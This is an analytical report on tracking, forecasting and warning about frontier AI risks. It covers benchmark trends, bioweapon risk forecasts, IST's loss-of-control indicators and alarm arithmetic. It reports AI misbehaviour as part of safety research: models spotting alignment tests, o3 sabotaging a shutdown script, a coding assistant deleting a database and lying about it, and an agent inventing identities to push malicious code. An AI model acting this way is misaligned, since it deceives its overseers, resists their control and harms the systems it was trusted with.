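The trend has mattered more than any single score. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, growing about 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's early 2026 update, estimated that for recent models it doubled about every three and a half months, growing roughly ten times a year. Newer models have since overtaken Opus 4.5. If growth had continued at ten times a year, a model released a year after Opus 4.5 would have had a horizon of about 48 hours, or six eight-hour working days. This is an extrapolation, and to check it METR would need many tasks that take people a week or more.

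### The Epoch index and the UK trends report

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model assigns each AI model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty. The further a model's ability is above a benchmark's difficulty, the higher its expected score. Epoch estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the published scores, so it can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks.

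The scale has no natural unit. Epoch AI fixed it by setting GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150 and an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130. GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, scored 158.6. The rise of 8.6 points in seven months is useful for comparing the pace of progress in different periods, but nobody can convert it into a number of additional cyberattacks. Small gaps are even less informative because the models' uncertainty ranges can overlap, as they do for GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 155.1 (153.0 to 157.2), and GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 156.2 (153.7 to 159.7).

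In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up around the arrival of "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. But an index built from one coding test, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggested that companies' recent training had not focused on such conditions. The faster rise on other measures may therefore partly reflect training aimed at the kinds of task they contain.

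The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first issued in December 2025, drew on about two years of the institute's own tests of more than thirty models. Average success on apprentice-level cyber security tasks rose from about one in ten in early 2024 to about half. The institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but the expert time needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. These results are closer to what a warning officer needs than a general index because they cover both dangerous abilities and the defences against them, but a report summarising two years of tests comes out too late to warn about a model that is about to launch.

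### Tests that models have outgrown

A test stops being useful for tracking when the best models get nearly everything right. If a model completes 39 of the 40 invented power-company intrusions, its successor can improve by only one task, however much more capable it is. Someone looking only at the scores might conclude that progress had stopped. The testers then need a harder set, and must run old and new models on both sets to keep the trend line.

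Benchmarks can also fail before models reach the maximum score. SWE-bench Verified, once a standard test of AI coding, gives models real software problems to fix and checks the fixes automatically. In February 2026, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. But the tests also passed fixes that people who maintain the software would not have accepted. In March 2026, METR reported in *Notes*, its page of informal research updates, that these maintainers would have refused roughly half of the AI fixes that passed. So the same score could understate a model's ability and overstate how useful its work was.

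Another problem with safety tests is that a model may behave differently if it recognises one. In a METR note from November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor examined 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of ability. They found that recent models were getting better at distinguishing alignment tests from ability tests, often by noticing that a setting looked fake or that a task was a trap. Consistently good alignment scores could therefore mean that models are becoming safer or that they are getting better at recognising the tests.

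### OpenAI's pretraining record

Even a perfect public test cannot measure a model that outsiders have never used. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. If a model gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 50 per cent, its loss on that piece is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. At 60 per cent, the loss falls to 0.51.

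METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown. Outsiders could not have measured this change before the release, so they learned of it most of a year after it began.

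The record covers a single company, and a lower loss on code does not translate directly into a particular ability, let alone a dangerous one. It did not call for an urgent warning, but it is the sort of general change that strategic warning is for. A safety institute that had known in the spring could have started building harder tests and hiring people to run them. A faster database would not have helped, because the evidence was inside OpenAI. In studies of intelligence failures, this is called a gap in collection, as with the Japanese carriers in 1941, and reorganizing outside analysts would not have closed it.

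### Which jobs the trackers do

| Tracker | What it records | How often | Probability of future harm? | Is anyone alerted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harms and near misses | Continuously, with a roundup every three months | No | No named official |
| OECD monitor | News of harms and possible harms | Daily | No, only "could plausibly" | No named official |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies | As editors add them | No | No named official |
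| MIT tracker | AIID incidents sorted by cause, risk and severity | When the team processes AIID reports | No | No named official |
| Loss of Control Observatory | AI misbehaviour that users post on X | Monthly totals | No | No named official |
| METR time horizon | Length of task a model completes half the time | When METR tests a model | No, only a chance of success on a task | No named official |
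| Epoch index | Combined benchmark scores | As new scores arrive | No, only an uncertainty range for the score | No named official |
| UK trends report | Tests of abilities and safeguards | First edition December 2025 | No | Not by the report, though the institute can contact ministers and companies directly |

All eight do tracking. METR, Epoch and the MIT team also do a little estimation, because they have to infer a horizon, an ability or a severity from incomplete evidence. But their results describe the present or the past, so a forecaster still has to estimate how likely future harm is. None of the trackers serves as a warning system on its own, although the UK institute has the contacts to do so.

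Frontier AI tracking is thus already separate from warning, with separate documents and mostly separate staff. But the trackers have no threshold, such as a time horizon or a monthly number of incidents, at which somebody must call an official. If an AIID editor opened a submission about an attack that was still under way, the entry form would have fields for the date, the developer, the deployer and the victims, but none for the person who could stop the attack.

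## Who estimates frontier AI risk, and how accurate have the estimates been?

An international panel of experts, the AI companies, forecasting groups and individual researchers produce the estimates of future harm that the trackers lack. Most of them work separately from the trackers, with different staff and documents, except the companies, which also run many of the tests their estimates rely on.

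### Expert synthesis and company assessments

The International AI Safety Report reviews published research and describes what it supports and where specialists disagree. Governments that nominated advisers cannot easily dismiss it as the work of one camp. But the 2026 edition came out in February, so it does not cover models released since. No one will be able to score its statement that progress "could slow or plateau" by 2030 for accuracy, either.

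AI companies test each new model and compare the results with thresholds they have set in advance. A typical example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model met its lower threshold, meaning it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the higher threshold, which is the ability to replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

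Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is longer and closer to an intelligence estimate. One part uses a series of numbered claims to assess whether misalignment could lead a model to cause a catastrophe. For example, Anthropic argues that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that if it existed, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent it from causing catastrophic harm.

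This layout lets critics dispute a particular step, but the wording is hard to interpret. "Very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent on the American intelligence scale, and "somewhat likely" is on neither government's scale. If "somewhat likely" meant 60 per cent, the two claims together would imply a 2 to 8 per cent chance of a hidden fault whose harm the company failed to prevent. Anthropic presumably means a much smaller chance, but readers cannot tell how small.

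### Forecasting groups and individual researchers

Metaculus publishes questions with a closing date and a rule for deciding the answer, then combines many people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute more often recruits a panel of specialists and superforecasters. It asks them for conditional forecasts, such as how likely an epidemic would be if AI reached a certain score on a virology test.

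An individual researcher can instead build a model and show every assumption. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases, expert opinion and the frequency of similar events to turn test results into a risk estimate. It supposes that AI increases by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply that an average epidemic of this kind would kill about 1.4 million people:

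12,000 ÷ (0.010 − 0.0015) ≈ 1.4 million

A reader who thinks that number is too high can change it and recalculate the risk, which is impossible with a verbal estimate such as "somewhat likely". Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and arrived at similar medians. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring because the report they reviewed already gave an answer.

### The 2025 study of AI and biological risk

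For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The institute called it the largest study of expert views on AI and bioweapons. The experts included staff of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks that study biosecurity. Of the 46, 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78 per cent had a doctorate.

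The participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then considered thirteen abilities that AI might have and several ways of reducing the danger. The median experts answered as follows:

| Assumption | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
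| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar results for the AI abilities. The last two rows are the most useful to an official because they contain estimates of how much of the added danger two policies could remove. One would require AI companies to make their safeguards harder to get around, and the other would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check customers and look for suspicious requests. The low figure applies only if both policies are in place.

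The 1.5 per cent figure depended on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in virology experiments. Most participants thought AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on this test until after 2030. The institute and its partner SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also passed another of the study's tests, which involved long written answers about biological threats.

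### When a test result should reopen an estimate

An invented expert shows why this result mattered. Suppose she gives AI a 10 per cent chance of passing the virology test by early 2026. She puts the risk of an epidemic at 1.5 per cent if it does and 0.17 per cent if it doesn't:

0.10 × 1.5% + 0.90 × 0.17% ≈ 0.3%

Once she learns that a model has passed, only the first branch remains, and her estimate should rise fivefold, to 1.5 per cent. If nobody tells her, she will keep giving 0.3 per cent even though her reasoning no longer supports it.

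Better communication alone would not have solved the problem, because someone had to produce the result first. According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers measured how AI compared with virologists because the forecasts had shown that the threshold mattered. This is a good example of using an estimate to decide what to measure. A safety institute could go further by listing the results that would most change each forecast and assigning someone to check for them. Trackers and forecasters could keep separate staff and documents, as long as a result on the list automatically reopened the estimate.

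Even then, the forecasters should not simply replace 0.3 per cent with 1.5 per cent. A model that passes the test years early may be more dangerous than they expected, but the test may also be a weaker sign of danger than they assumed. A later trial gave some reason to doubt the test.

### A forecast that was wrong in the other direction

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether AI helped novices do laboratory work. It gave 153 people eight weeks, the necessary materials and very little instruction. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the AI models of summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The most important tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless type of virus that laboratories often use.

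In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The groups were roughly equal in size, so the actual percentages amount to about five people succeeding without AI and four with it. The trial could easily have missed a small benefit, but its results are hard to reconcile with the large benefit most forecasters expected. The superforecasters' estimates were closer than the virologists', although Parry and colleagues warn that this comparison is noisy.

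Before they saw the results, these forecasters put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 per cent. This is odd, because AI had by then passed the virology test that led the earlier panel to estimate 1.5 per cent. The new question was even slightly broader, since it included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The second panel had different members, some of whom may not have known about the virology result. They may also have thought that answering questions about experiments was very different from doing them.

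Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning how the novices had done. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, thirty left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2 per cent, and the answers moved closer together. The forecasters have also said in advance how they would interpret one possible result of the next trial. Parry and colleagues had asked them to suppose that a repeat in 2026 found that AI raised the success rate from 5 to 25 per cent, and their median estimate of the risk in that case was 0.7 per cent.

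The two studies suggest that the forecasters expected high test scores too late and practical help too early. These errors partly cancel out in an estimate of epidemic risk. But the novices used models from mid-2025, and in September 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known weapon. The forecasters expected only 7 per cent of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat. A cautious company judgement and a laboratory success rate can both be right, but nobody can say whether the forecasters' lower estimate is out of date until someone repeats the trial.

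### How AI forecasters caught up

Forecasts about AI's forecasting ability have a more complete record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts a disagreement over how long AI would take to match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected ten to fifteen years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two and was much closer. In July 2026 the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, its ongoing comparison of human and machine forecasts.

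The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), he said they were now close. His earlier statement was probably accurate when he made it, but an organisation that relied on it for a year would have badly underrated the models.

Metaculus found a similar change. Its summer 2026 comparison matched a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question.

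| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero would mean equal performance. The summer gap was effectively a tie. Its p-value was 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94 per cent of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system. A team of all 274 systems scored −12.08, so choosing good systems also mattered.

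These results make it practical to keep estimates up to date. A panel of 46 biologists cannot meet every time someone publishes a test result, but an AI system can revise a forecast the same day and pass any large change to a person. AI systems have forecast well on questions that resolve within months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, but nobody has shown that AI, or anyone else, can forecast AI catastrophes equally well. An AI system asked to estimate the danger from AI also has a conflict of interest if it is misaligned, so people should check those forecasts especially carefully.

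### Forecasts of superintelligence in November 2026

Well-informed people still disagree widely about the next few years. Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that by 2030 AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

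Later that month, Patel interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes their main disagreement as how likely an "intelligence explosion" is, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Paul Christiano, who had spoken in Toronto of a "high risk" of takeover, also gave some figures that month. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports them in his summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

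| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Patel, 13 November | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Christiano, reported 20 November | 1 in 3 chance within a year of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, if nobody slows development |
| Erdil, 27 November | About 20% chance before 2029 of an intelligence explosion that makes AI better than any human expert |
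| Kokotajlo, 27 November | More than 50% chance of the same event |

Only Erdil and Kokotajlo were answering the same question. Christiano also thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. That is a separate forecast, and multiplying it by his 1 in 3 would be a mistake.

Erdil attributes most of his disagreement with Kokotajlo to one assumption: whether better software alone can keep accelerating AI research when the supply of computer chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. A simple model shows why this matters so much:

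Time for the next advance = time for the last one × growth in work needed ÷ growth in research speed

Suppose the first advance takes twelve months, and each later one needs 1.5 times as much work. If every advance doubles the speed of research, the next two take nine and about seven months, and progress accelerates. But if researchers have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments, speed might grow by only 1.2 times per advance, and the next two would take fifteen and about nineteen months. These figures are invented, but they show how a modest disagreement about chips can lead to a large one about when superintelligence will arrive. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027.

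Patel's argument also assumes that AI research resembles the mathematics in which AI has advanced so quickly. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that current AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replies that AI companies mostly need methods that work in practice, and that AI is good at such well-defined problems. Patel also cites METR's finding that well-defined work at Anthropic progressed twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI.

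The finding supports Patel's claim that AI already speeds up research, but it doesn't settle the argument about chips. A reader told Patel that AI was not having this effect in their own job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel agreed that current systems lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. A company's research could therefore speed up long before most offices noticed much change.

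### What the track record cannot settle

None of this shows whether anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. If the annual risk of an epidemic were 0.3 per cent, the chance of ten years without one would be 97 per cent. If the annual risk were 1.5 per cent, the chance would be 86 per cent. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore be weak evidence about which estimate was right, even though one is five times the other.

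Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which superforecasters generally gave lower odds of biological catastrophe than specialists did. For natural diseases, though, the superforecasters' median was slightly higher, at 1 per cent against 0.85 per cent. We still can't tell which group was right, but researchers can score people on related questions that have answers, such as the laboratory trial. In the study by Parry and colleagues, the fifteen forecasters who were most accurate on the trial put the outbreak risk only modestly lower than the whole group did, at 0.18 per cent against 0.3 per cent.

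A panel's median estimate can also make the panel look more certain than it is. Before the results came out, a quarter of those forecasters put the outbreak risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high. An official who sees only the median of 0.3 per cent would not know how widely the estimates varied.

Companies have better evidence about their own models but also more to gain from a reassuring answer. They choose the tests and set the thresholds. In its August report, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, so an outsider who compares reports over time must check whether the model, the threshold or both changed. In September the company also reassured readers that Mythos 5.1's effect on its research was in line with current trends, but an effect can match the trend and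 still be large if the trend is steep.

Companies that assess their own risk can still respond to bad news. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic misalignment from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber security tests. METR's outside tests of Mythos 5.1 were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model's ability to automate AI research posed a low risk. Outside testing like this is probably the best available check, because independent forecasters who see only public documents are no substitute for testers with access to the model.

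Even a careful company may be surprised by its next model. In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 remained below its higher threshold for biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that testing would catch a step change in advance. Anthropic also admits in its August report that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale", meaning the size of the model or its training. Tests measure only existing models. If three models in a row score 20, 24 and 28 per cent and the fourth scores 75, the first three results would have been a poor basis for planning. A useful estimate would include the probability of such a jump, even if only as a rough judgement.

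### Estimating the damage in advance

All these forecasts mainly concern whether and when something will happen, rather than how much damage it would do. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026), Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, and his co-writers Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit propose that the US government estimate the damage by copying an exercise it already runs for terrorism.

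Under a law passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government shares some of the losses from terrorism with private insurers, as Naamane (2025), in *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act*, explains. Since 2016 the Treasury has also asked insurers for data every year, and part of the exercise requires them to estimate the cost of an attack that has never happened:

1. The Treasury's insurance office writes a detailed scenario. The 2026 one has terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud computing provider.
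2. It specifies such details as the crash site, the buildings affected and how long the cloud service takes to recover.
3. Each insurer estimates its losses, including property damage, lost business and disability claims, and works out how much the government would have to pay.
4. An outside organisation combines the answers and gives the Treasury anonymous totals.

Since 2017 all but the smallest insurers in the programme have had to take part, and at least 90 per cent respond. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. The government spends only $4 million to $7 million a year running the programme. Carpenter and colleagues think an AI version would build expertise and prompt officials to consider precautions before a disaster, even if its estimates were imprecise.

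They accept that an AI disaster could be global and set off others, making it much harder to model than a bomb in one city. But they argue that many of the losses would resemble ones insurers already understand, since a power cut costs a factory much the same whatever caused it. They also point out that in the autumn of 2001 many people thought terrorism was uninsurable too. These are good reasons to try the exercise with a few limited scenarios, such as an attack on a cloud provider or a regional power grid.

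Carpenter and colleagues also argue that the discipline of insurance would reduce the weight given to implausible disasters. This is less convincing, because insurers in the terrorism exercise assume that the attack has happened. They estimate its cost, and somebody else must supply the probability. If a $240 billion AI disaster had a 1 per cent chance each year, the expected loss would be $2.4 billion a year, and a precaution that halved that chance would be worth up to $1.2 billion a year.

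Prepared figures would also help in an emergency. A tester who finds a faulty safeguard has no time to work out what a blackout would cost, but she could quote a figure insurers had calculated months earlier. The method would be much less useful for the takeover that Christiano fears, because insurers have no experience of comparable losses and the greatest harms would not appear as insurance claims.

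## Which signs should trigger an urgent AI warning, and how sure must the sender be?

A safety institute needs a warning threshold, the level of evidence or probability at which it must send a warning, because a forecast and an estimate of the damage don't settle whether to alert a minister immediately. It could define the threshold by signs, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's servers, or by a number, such as a 4 per cent chance of disaster. It probably needs both, so that testers know what to look for and how worried to be when they find it.

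### Seven signs of losing control

One detailed public list of warning signs covers loss of control, in which an AI system goes beyond its limits and its operators can no longer stop it or undo the results. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) drew up the list in *AI Loss of Control Risk* for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. They adapted the method Cold War intelligence services used to watch for attacks, and like Grabo they distinguish indicators from indications. They developed their seven indicators through interviews, two crisis exercises, and four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts.

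| Indicator | What the AI system does |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to behave |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable users, or works on operators or other AI systems to gain access |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs by misstating or leaving out important information |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement, for example by hiding errors |
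| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, permissions, data or human help beyond its limits |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less truthful or less careful about safety guidelines |

Some warning signs are easy to test. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a task and set up a script to shut them down partway through. In the first trials, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage but did not end it for every model. Such sabotage is a useful warning sign because two observers can agree on whether the script ran.

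Goal misgeneralisation is much harder to define. In the clearest example, researchers trained an AI to play a simple video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the AI ignored it and kept running to the right. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also count insecure code written by AI assistants as goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found security flaws in about 12 per cent of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. Insecure code is a real problem, but human programmers write it too, and it is hardly evidence that anyone is losing control of a model.

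Several of the indicators also overlap. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a live database after repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told its operator that the data could not be restored. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues classify this as deception, self-preservation and scheming, but all three labels depend largely on the same observation, that the assistant hid what it had done. Their definition of self-preservation includes hiding errors, and a system can hardly scheme without deceiving someone. An agent that tricks a person into giving it a password also fits two indicators, manipulation and acquiring resources.

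### One incident, several levels

The overlap matters because IST's warning levels depend partly on how many indicators appear together.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Several research findings of the same indicator, or isolated incidents in real use |
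| 3, high | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or setting; signs that become more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, severe | Widespread real incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; systems able to act outside their limits and undermine safety measures |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections do not work and there is large-scale harm; or a system has pursued its own goals, with effects spreading through connected systems or critical infrastructure |

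The deleted database was an isolated incident in real use, which puts it at Level 2. But it also met Level 4 criteria, because it involved three indicators along with concealment and measurable harm. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues separate most of the Level 4 criteria with semicolons and don't say whether a case must meet all of them or only one.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) faced the same difficulty when it first used the scale on new events. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (August 2026) assessed three groups of incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. The group that worried its analysts most took place during cyber security tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). An agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer. A human maintainer saw through the attempt and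 refused the code.

The analysts found three indicators in this case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. That meets one criterion for Level 4 and exceeds one for Level 3. Someone who stressed that the behaviour occurred during a test could argue for Level 1. IST chose Level 2 because the behaviour had reached real systems and all the incidents shared one indicator, resource acquisition.

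Level 2 may well be sensible, since AISI found no evidence that the attempt did any harm. But the rating reflects the analysts' judgement more than the written criteria, and another group could rate the same case two levels higher on the same scale.

The rating also didn't show whether the danger had grown. In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues declined to state the current level, although the database incident in their report already met a criterion for Level 2. An official who read "Level 2" in August therefore could not tell whether the level had changed since February, which a strategic warning should make clear.

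A scale is easier to apply if it measures fewer things at once. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades loss of control only by how severe it is and how long it lasts, and distinguishes "deviation" from "bounded" and "strict" loss of control. Such a scale is better for describing a loss of control than for spotting one in advance. IST could keep its early signs and remove most of the confusion by rating separately how widespread a behaviour is, how well the system hides it and how much harm it has done.

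### Does a higher level oblige anyone to act?

The *Q&A* from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) says the levels should help policymakers see when to pause, take stock and intervene. But no level names anyone who must act or sets a deadline. After choosing Level 2, IST's analysts asked policymakers and companies, who had no duty to respond, to pay attention and to seek answers to a list of questions, such as who else the incidents had affected.

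US military watch conditions, known as WATCHCONs, have a similar weakness, but they are better defined. The Intercept's *In a Nutshell* (2018) reproduces a leaked National Security Agency note from 2006 that explains the system. An organisation first defines a narrow problem, such as "Russian military action in Georgia", and then reports its "degree of concern" about that problem alone:

- WATCHCON V: no active problem.
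- WATCHCON IV: conditions in which a crisis could develop.
- WATCHCON III: a potential crisis.
- WATCHCON II: a probable crisis, perhaps with limited warning time.
- WATCHCON I: an imminent or actual crisis, perhaps with no further warning time.

With the narrow definition, one level doesn't have to cover everything from buggy code to a runaway agent. The levels also show how much warning time may be left, unlike IST's. An AI version might cover only "an agent from this company operating on outside servers without permission" and indicate whether testers expect to see anything more before serious harm occurs.

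Even so, according to the 2006 note, a change of level is not directly tied to the resources devoted to a problem. The top two levels should only prompt managers to consider whether they are doing enough. The duty to warn comes from elsewhere, such as the Department of Defense directive, which makes the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate responsible for providing indications and warning to the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

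A high watch condition does not require a high probability. In March 2021, as Russian forces gathered near Ukraine, General Tod Wolters, the commander of US forces in Europe, reportedly raised the watch level for Ukraine to the highest. *EUCOM raises threat level for Ukraine as Russia builds up forces* (Vandiver, 2021) attributes this to the New York Times, and the Pentagon refused to confirm it. The following month, a member of Congress asked Wolters how likely an invasion was in the next few weeks. He answered "low to medium", according to Space War's *Reduced likelihood of Russia invading Ukraine*. The two judgements are compatible because a war would have been terrible and there might have been little time for another warning, so even a modest probability justified close attention.

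A commander who raises a WATCHCON is mainly telling people to be more concerned, but the US military has also used levels that require action. An order held by the National Security Archive describes INFOCON, a scale of five readiness levels, from normal to maximum, for protecting military computer networks. Commanders have a standard set of measures to apply, so when they declare a higher INFOCON, they are ordering people to act.

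AI companies' capability thresholds are closer to INFOCON. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) explains why the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against theft and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its testers had not established that the model had reached the threshold for these safeguards, but the company applied them because the testers could no longer clearly rule this out, as they had for every earlier model.

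Anthropic's rule is a good way to set a threshold when tests are inconclusive, because doubt leads to more protection. If the rule had required testers to prove the danger, doubt would have led to less. However, Anthropic can rewrite its own rule, and a safety institute deciding whether to issue an urgent warning still needs an estimate of the probability of harm.

### How often a good alarm is wrong

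Suppose that 1 per cent of new AI models have a hidden fault that will cause a serious accident unless someone intervenes. A safety institute has an alarm that goes off for 90 per cent of the faulty models and for 5 per cent of the sound ones. All these figures are invented. Most people would expect an alarm this accurate to be right most of the time, but it is wrong far more often than it is right:

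| | Faulty models | Sound models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 99 | 117 |
| No alarm | 2 | 1,881 | 1,883 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

Only 18 of the 117 alarms are real, or about 15 per cent. Sound models far outnumber faulty ones, so even a small error rate among the sound ones produces most of the alarms. An alarm is still informative, because it raises the probability of a fault from 1 per cent to about 15 per cent.

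Catching every faulty model would raise the share of alarms that are real only slightly, to 17 per cent. Cutting false alarms among sound models from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would raise it to 48 per cent. The best signs of rare dangers are therefore those that harmless systems almost never show. For example, an agent inventing several identities to pressure a stranger is a better sign than insecure code, which is very common.

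The same arithmetic shows why overlapping indicators are a problem. If a second sign is just as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated, seeing both raises the probability of a fault from 15 to 77 per cent. A third such sign raises it to 98 per cent. On this reasoning, IST is right to treat three indicators in one case as much more serious than one. But if "deception", "scheming" and "self-preservation" all describe the same lie, the probability should stay at 15 per cent, and an analyst who counted them separately would wrongly put it at 98 per cent.

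### When a doubtful warning is worth acting on

Whether 15 per cent is enough depends on what it costs to act and how much good acting would do. Let p be the probability of the harm, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of acting and r the share of the loss that acting would prevent. Someone who does nothing has an expected loss of:

p × L

Someone who acts pays C for certain, and still bears the part of the loss that the action cannot prevent:

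C + p × (1 − r) × L

Acting is better when its total is lower. This is the case when C is less than p × r × L, or:

p > C ÷ (r × L)

Suppose, again using invented figures, that delaying a model costs £1 million, an accident would cost £50 million, and a delay would prevent half of that loss. The threshold for delaying is then 1 ÷ (0.5 × 50), or 4 per cent. An alarm that is right 15 per cent of the time is well above that threshold, so the company should delay the model every time the alarm sounds, although about five delays in six will turn out to have been unnecessary.

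The delays would cost £117 million over all 117 alarms. They would prevent £25 million of damage in each of the 18 real cases, or £450 million altogether, which leaves a gain of £333 million.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that even a 5 per cent probability of the worst case should be enough to make loss of control a national security priority. They do not derive the figure or say what period it covers. Under the rule, 5 per cent is the correct threshold only if the loss that action could prevent is twenty times the cost of acting. For a real catastrophe, the loss would be much larger than that and the threshold much lower.

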